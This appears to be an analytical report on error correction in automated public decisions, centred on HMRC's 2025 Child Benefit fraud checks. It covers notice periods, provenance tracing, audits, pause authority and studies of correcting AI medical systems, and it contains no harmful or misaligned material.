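| Payment | Stopped at once | Stopped at once | Stopped only after a month without a reply |
| Travel data | Flights, past 12 months | Flights, past five years | Flights, ferries and Channel Tunnel |
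| Enquiries | 3,656 | 23,794 | 50 a week at first; almost 4,100 by late July |
| Found ineligible | 61% | 39% | Almost half of the first 650 closed |

The travel data could not prove that anyone had left. Airlines send passenger details before departure, so a parent who cancelled a trip looked the same as one who had gone. A family that flew out and came home by ferry seemed never to have returned, as did families from Northern Ireland who flew back to Dublin and drove across the border.

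In the pilot, experienced staff caught some of these mistakes by looking for continuing UK wages. HMRC had too few of these staff in time for the first rollout and thought the check too complicated for the temporary workers it used instead. At a workshop, operational and policy staff therefore moved the check to the end of the process. HMRC also lengthened the form from 14 questions to 73 for travel to most of Europe.

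Part of the fall from 61% to 39% is due to how HMRC counted. Its total for the pilot left out families whom the payroll check had cleared. When the National Audit Office included these families in both versions, it found 54% ineligible in the pilot and 38% in the first rollout.

In *Child Benefit*, a ministerial answer to parliament, Tomlinson (2026) says HMRC realized in mid-October 2025 that removing the check had drawn in the wrong people. The detection lag was therefore about ten weeks. HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of October, so the containment lag was about two weeks, far shorter than in Robodebt. But those two weeks were among the busiest, with 5,240 enquiries, more than a fifth of the total, opened in the week beginning 20 October.

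### How long eligible families waited

HMRC then ran a simpler payroll check on the open cases and let parents confirm by phone that they lived in Britain. It had closed 76% of the enquiries on eligible claimants by mid-November and 93% by the end of the year. It backdated their payments.

HMRC had no data on the average time it took to restart a payment, but published totals allow a rough estimate. The average length of an enquiry is the average closing date minus the average opening date, so the calculation doesn't require matching individual cases. The average opening date was around 5 October, based on HMRC's weekly figures. The average closing date for eligible families was in late November, based on monthly figures in a letter to parliament from HMRC's chief executive (Marks, 2026). If eligible families' enquiries opened at the same pace as everyone else's, these families waited about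 seven weeks on average.

### Why the published shares differ

In January 2026, HMRC reported that it had restarted Child Benefit payments for 17,048 of the 23,794 claimants (71%), according to *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* (Dunton, 2026). The Public Accounts Committee's inquiry page, *HMRC's anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026), gives the figure as "over 70%." The National Audit Office later put the share of claimants who were eligible at 59%.

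The higher figure was wrong because HMRC had included cases that its staff had screened but never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), a summary of a letter HMRC sent in March. Marks now puts the number of people confirmed as eligible by the end of December at 12,800. By late July 2026 the number had risen to 14,400, or 61% of closed cases, partly because HMRC changed some decisions after people asked it to reconsider.

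The National Audit Office says in a press statement that "over 8000" eligible claimants lost payments without warning. That figure seems to leave out 5,327 people whose payments HMRC also stopped before the later payroll check cleared them.

The share found ineligible changed even more over time, from 8% of closed cases in December to 41% in February. Families who could prove their case answered first, and HMRC waited until January and February to close most of the cases where people never replied. The second rollout may show the same pattern. Its "almost half" comes from 650 closed cases out of almost 4,100, so the final share could be higher.

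Even the later figures are uncertain. Some of the 9,300 people HMRC counts as ineligible may have missed the letters, while some who confirmed by phone without documents may have left the country.

### What HMRC expected to save

HMRC used the pilot to project savings of £366 million over five years, about £14 for every £1 spent. The government usually expects at least £3. The first rollout saved an estimated £60 million, less than half of the £128 million planned for the year. Marks wrote in September that the five-year total would fall short of the roughly £350 million in the 2024 budget.

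The £60 million works out at about £6,300 for each ineligible claim. An average family receives about £40 a week, so HMRC appears to assume that these claims would otherwise have continued for around three years. Undetected overpayments are also long-lasting errors, and a system that never stopped payments would leave them all in place.

### Notice before action

An institution that gives notice sends the person its reasons for a decision and waits before putting it into effect. Someone who points out an error in time loses nothing, because the error ends before the decision takes effect. Notice also shortens the time it takes to detect an error, because the reasons go first to the person who knows most about the facts.

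Giving notice before stopping payments means that people who aren't entitled to them are paid for a few more weeks, and it warns anyone committing fraud. Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown* reports that HMRC promised a month's notice in November 2025, after a parliamentary committee had criticized its methods. Under the new process, HMRC expects to stop payments only for people who don't respond, typically for up to five weeks before it makes a final decision. HMRC changed the payroll check, the forms and the travel data at the same time, so the second rollout can't show how much of any improvement is due to notice.

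Notifying people before acting protects them only if the institution doesn't treat a failure to reply as proof against them. Under Robodebt, people were also sent letters first. HMRC still ends a parent's claim if they don't answer two letters, and a parent who is in hospital or has moved house could miss both. During the first months of the second rollout, HMRC staff also phoned and texted claimants, which makes such mistakes less likely but takes time.

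### Provisional findings that expire

A provisional finding can prompt someone to open a file but cannot stop a payment, start a debt or go to another agency. If Dana's fraud flag had stayed provisional until someone compared the payslips with the payroll entry, the overnight transfer would not have sent it to the childcare agency. An expiry date adds protection in case everyone forgets the flag. For example, the flag might lapse after 60 days unless an officer renews it with new evidence.

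Expiry dates limit how long an undetected error can last. They also delete true findings when staff are too busy to renew them, and if renewal takes a single click, staff may renew everything, including the errors. There is little direct evidence on how well expiry dates work, but some systems use them. NHS England's vaccine risk calculation, for example, has a five-year limit on BMI readings.

An institution also needs a way to decide which findings to hold back. Seck (2026), in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, tested a system for doing this on appeals against insurers' refusals to pay for treatment. It breaks an appeal into steps, has a language model challenge its own conclusion, and holds the case for a human if the conclusion seems doubtful.

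According to the paper's text, the system answered ten of the 11 test cases correctly, but the results table shows nine. The system held seven cases for review, including the two it got wrong. In the same table, two simpler ways of prompting a language model got five and four cases right, and neither could hold a case for review.

This is weak evidence that the system knows when it is wrong. If it had picked seven cases at random, the chance of including both errors would have been

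7/11 × 6/10 = 0.38, or 38%.

Seck designed both the system and the test, used only one kind of appeal, and chose cases to expose the failures the system was meant to prevent. Holding seven of every 11 cases would also leave a busy office with most of its old workload. Reviewers sample 10% of the other cases, so a wrong answer the system was confident about would have a 90% chance of taking effect without anyone reviewing it.

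### Small first batches

If an institution starts with a few cases and waits for the results, a fault affects fewer people before someone detects it, even if detection takes just as long. But the institution also works through its cases more slowly. At 50 new cases a week, HMRC would open only 2,600 enquiries a year, while it based its savings forecast on finding around 75,000 ineligible claims in five years.

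HMRC started small in August 2025, opening about 2,000 enquiries in the first seven weeks, then increased the pace to as many as 5,240 a week. But it made its first decisions on these cases only in October, so it expanded before it could know how many families were eligible. If it had waited for those results, almost 22,000 other claimants would have kept their payments in the meantime.

The pilot was also a small batch, and HMRC changed the process afterwards, so the pilot's finding that travel data worked well with an early payroll check no longer described the system HMRC was running. HMRC noticed only after the first rollout began that the travel data now covered five years instead of one. An absence four years ago is weak evidence of where a family lives today, and some of the children had not been born at the time.

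Small batches can miss problems that affect a small group. In the first rollout, HMRC stopped payments to 826 people in Northern Ireland, of whom 744 (90%) were eligible. Dunton reports that an HMRC official told parliament the pilot had probably included only about 140 Northern Irish cases, which the official said was too few to reveal the problem. But if nine in ten of those 140 had been eligible, a breakdown by region would probably have shown it. A weekly batch of 50, though, would include only about two people from Northern Ireland, so the same pattern might take months to appear.

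### Tracing where an error went

A *provenance record* stores where a piece of information came from and which later decisions used it. Suppose Dana's payroll mismatch is numbered 4417. The fraud finding lists 4417 as its source, and the debt, the childcare decision and the register entry each list the fraud finding's number. When an officer cancels 4417, a search can follow these numbers to find all four later records.

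This mainly shortens the time it takes to correct copies of an error. Officers at the childcare agency would still have to review their own decision, because the record shows that they used the fraud finding but not whether they would have decided differently without it. They may have had another reason to refuse.

The hospital software that Grattan and colleagues studied already records the source of each character in a note, so detailed tracing is possible. Tracing is harder across organizations, because they would all have to store the same numbers and keep them when they replace their computers. The record can also be dangerous, because a blackmailer or a curious clerk could misuse a searchable list of everyone who received a false fraud finding about Dana.

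Smith and Judeh (2026), in *A prebill control plane for record integrity*, propose that American hospitals keep AI-generated drafts, clinicians' edits and links to the supporting evidence. Reviewers would check them after staff had assigned billing codes but before the hospital sent the bill, when the record is almost complete and still fairly easy to correct. A wrong note may already have affected the patient's treatment by then, so the proposal does not replace checks at the bedside. The paper includes no outcome data, and Smith works for a vendor.

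### Telling everyone who received it

Once an institution knows who holds copies, it can send each holder a correction. European data protection law already requires this in most cases. The message is more useful if the institution identifies the wrong entry, gives the right one and asks the recipient to confirm the change.

The confirmation matters because small failure rates add up. Suppose five organizations hold a false entry and each message has a 90% chance of getting the entry corrected. The chance that all five copies end up right is

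0.9⁵ = 0.59, or 59%.

If the sender follows up on missing confirmations and fixes nine in ten of the remaining errors, each copy has a 99% chance of being correct, and the chance that all five are correct rises to 95%.

Recipients need staff and software that can act on a correction, as the Dutch agencies' trouble with quashed decisions shows. A correction can also be wrong, and an automatic message would spread it as efficiently as the original error. Corrections should therefore carry sources and expiry dates too.

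*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) suggests a similar arrangement for research by AI agents, which can build on each other's results before anyone has checked them. A journal would treat publication as provisional and link each correction to later work that depends on the disputed finding. The idea is untested, but it addresses a problem that also arises in medicine when one AI tool summarizes another's summary.

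### Correcting an AI system

A correction may go to an AI system that will keep making decisions about the same person. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how such systems respond to correction. They replayed medical cases in stages, giving an AI only the information a doctor would have had at each stage. At the AI's first serious error, they copied the case and continued it in several ways. In one copy, they told the AI only that its decision had been rejected and that it should reconsider. In another, they told it the problem, the right action and the reason for that action.

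Clinicians judged the results for 150 errors.

| Result | Bare rejection | Correction with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Original error gone at the next stage | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| Defensible recovery at the next stage | 15.0% | 56.0% |
| New, unrelated safety problem within two stages | 19.7% | 30.2% |

A recovery counted as defensible if the error was gone and the AI's next decision was at least reasonable and not potentially unsafe. The same correction worked about as well in ordinary prose as in structured form, so its content made the difference. A reviewer who can only click "reject" gives the AI little information it can use to correct the error.

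One correction may not be enough. As the last row shows, only 39.6% of the corrected cases had a defensible recovery with no new safety problem over the next two stages. The corrections were rarely at fault. Chen and colleagues think the AI sometimes kept following a correction after new test results had made it out of date. Similarly, a benefits AI corrected to treat Dana's March payroll entry as two months' pay might wrongly halve her April pay too.

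The difference of 10.5 percentage points in new problems could plausibly be as small as 2 or as large as 19, and clinicians often disagreed about what counted as unsafe. Most of the systems were fairly small models, and the strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol, is no longer among the newest, so newer models may recover better. The experiment also supplied the right answer, which a real reviewer may not have.

It still suggests two inexpensive precautions. A reviewer who rejects an AI's decision should have to say what was wrong with it, and someone should check the next few decisions in the same case. The second takes more staff time, but only in cases where the AI has already made a mistake.

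### Re-checking similar cases

When one person proves a decision was wrong, software can find other people's decisions that share the same feature and test them again. If Dana's employer filed two months' wages under one date, the agency could search for every flag that rests on a payroll entry from that employer. This shortens the detection lag and the correction lag for people who never complained.

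HMRC's late payroll check is the best evidence in this section. It had cleared 5,327 claimants by mid-November 2025, more than a third of those the National Audit Office counts as eligible. The exact number is uncertain because, according to Tomlinson, HMRC cannot completely separate claimants cleared using payroll data from those who sent evidence. But thousands of parents probably got their money back sooner because HMRC checked records it already held.

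The check was less thorough than the pilot's and tended to favor the claimant, so it may have cleared some people who had left. An agency must also decide what counts as a similar case. If it searches only for Dana's employer, it misses other employers with the same habit, but if it searches for every payroll mismatch, it may have to reopen most of its fraud cases. The agency must also have kept the old data and version of the rule.

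### Auditing decisions that nobody appealed

A random audit can find errors whose victims don't know about them or have given up. It shortens the detection lag for systematic errors. If a fraction *p* of decisions is wrong and auditors check *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one error is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 2% of decisions are wrong, auditors who check 100 at random have an 87% chance of finding at least one error, assuming they recognize it. At half an hour per decision, that takes 50 hours. To have a 95% chance of finding an error that affects one decision in 1,000, they would need to check about 3,000, so they should take extra samples from small groups where a fault might be concentrated.

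Finding one error doesn't show whether it is part of a pattern. Smith and Judeh suggest sampling AI-influenced records and sorting the statements in them into supported, unsupported and impossible to judge. The error rate is the share of unsupported statements among those that could be judged. If it exceeds a preset limit, the hospital would investigate, narrow the tool's use or pause it. No published trial has tested their method, but random checks have worked elsewhere. The US inspector general used a sample of Medicare Advantage denials to estimate an error rate that could not be calculated from appeal statistics.

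The auditor, like any second reviewer, needs evidence that the first reviewer did not have. For child benefit, the auditor might phone the family or ask the school whether the child still attends.

### A person who can pause the system

Audits and complaints can't shorten the containment lag unless somebody has the authority to act on them. HMRC had not made any one senior official responsible for the child benefit check. Its internal auditors found that staff had made key decisions, including the one to move the payroll check, without enough scrutiny from more senior staff.

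A named owner would receive the error figures and could stop new decisions without waiting for a committee or final legal advice. In Australia, the department took almost ten months to pause the unlawful cancellations, partly because it was waiting for lawyers. A pause is easy to reverse, so it should need less proof than a permanent change.

Delay can still be expensive. When HMRC stopped, it put off investigating about 14,700 matches. If 39% of those claimants were ineligible and received the average £40 a week, the delay cost about £230,000 a week, or around £4 million by the time enquiries resumed in March. HMRC can try to recover some of that, but collecting from people who have moved abroad may be hard.

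People with the authority to pause a system may also fail to use it, as happened in Robodebt. A rule set in advance makes the decision to pause harder to put off. In July 2025, for example, HMRC could have decided to pause if more than half of the first 500 completed enquiries concerned eligible families. The system's owner could still override the rule but would have to give a reason.

*Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) reviews research on how countries govern AI. It uses the term "authoritative corrigibility" for whether evidence of a problem can reach a body with the power to require a correction. Tran finds that published national statistics mostly don't measure this. Measuring how quickly anyone pauses a system requires dates from real incidents, because an organization chart shows only who may pause it.

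### When to act first and when to ask

An internal HMRC document said that stopping payments before asking claimants would protect public funds and prompt people to make contact, according to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*. Most claimants in the pilot were ineligible, which seemed to support the policy.

A simple comparison shows when this makes sense. For each person the system flags, let

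- *e* be the chance that the person is eligible,
- *t* the number of weeks it takes to correct a wrongly stopped payment,
- *h* the harm per week to someone whose payment has wrongly stopped, in pounds,
- *n* the number of weeks of notice, and
- *b* the weekly payment lost to an ineligible claimant.

The expected costs are

acting first = *e* × *t* × *h*

asking first = (1 − *e*) × *n* × *b*.

In the first rollout, *e* was about 0.6 and *t* about seven weeks. With four weeks' notice and an average payment of £40, asking first would have cost 0.4 × 4 × 40 = £64 per person. Acting first cost 0.6 × 7 × *h*, or 4.2*h*, where *h* is the harm, in pounds, of a week without the money. Asking first is therefore better if *h* is more than about £15. This harm includes things like late fees, borrowing and worry, but not the back payment. Some families would hardly notice a delay, but for one already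 behind on rent, a single late fee could exceed £15.

The table applies the same formula to other cases, again with four weeks' notice and a £40 payment.

| Case | Eligible share (*e*) | Weeks to correct (*t*) | Asking first is better if weekly harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rollout | 60% | 7 | £15 |
| Same list, faster correction | 60% | 1 | £107 |
| Pilot's list | 39% | 7 | £36 |
| Accurate list, fast correction | 10% | 1 | £1,440 |

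Acting before checking is easier to justify when targeting is better, correction is faster or the weekly loss is larger. A bank usually blocks a suspicious card payment immediately, and rightly so, even if most such alerts are false. A thief could spend hundreds of pounds within the hour, while an honest customer can unblock the card by text message in a few minutes. If a mistake causes permanent harm, as it can when a patient loses rehabilitation, acting before checking is hard to justify even with accurate targeting.

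The formula assumes that every eligible person answers the notice in time. If one in five doesn't, asking first prevents only 80% of the harm, and the £15 threshold rises to £19. The loss can also be much larger than four weeks of payments if a warning allows people to forge evidence or move stolen money. If the agency later recovers half of what it overpaid, asking first costs half as much.

The case for asking child benefit claimants before stopping their payments looks strong. Four more weeks of payments to all 9,300 people found ineligible would have cost about £1.5 million, or 2.5% of the £60 million that HMRC says the first rollout saved.

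HMRC could also have reduced *e* by checking payroll data before choosing either option. If each check took £10 of staff time, checking all 23,794 claimants would have cost about £238,000, or £45 for each of the 5,327 people the later check cleared. At £15 of harm a week, seven weeks without payment comes to £105, so the early check would have been worth its cost even for families who could manage without the money for a while.
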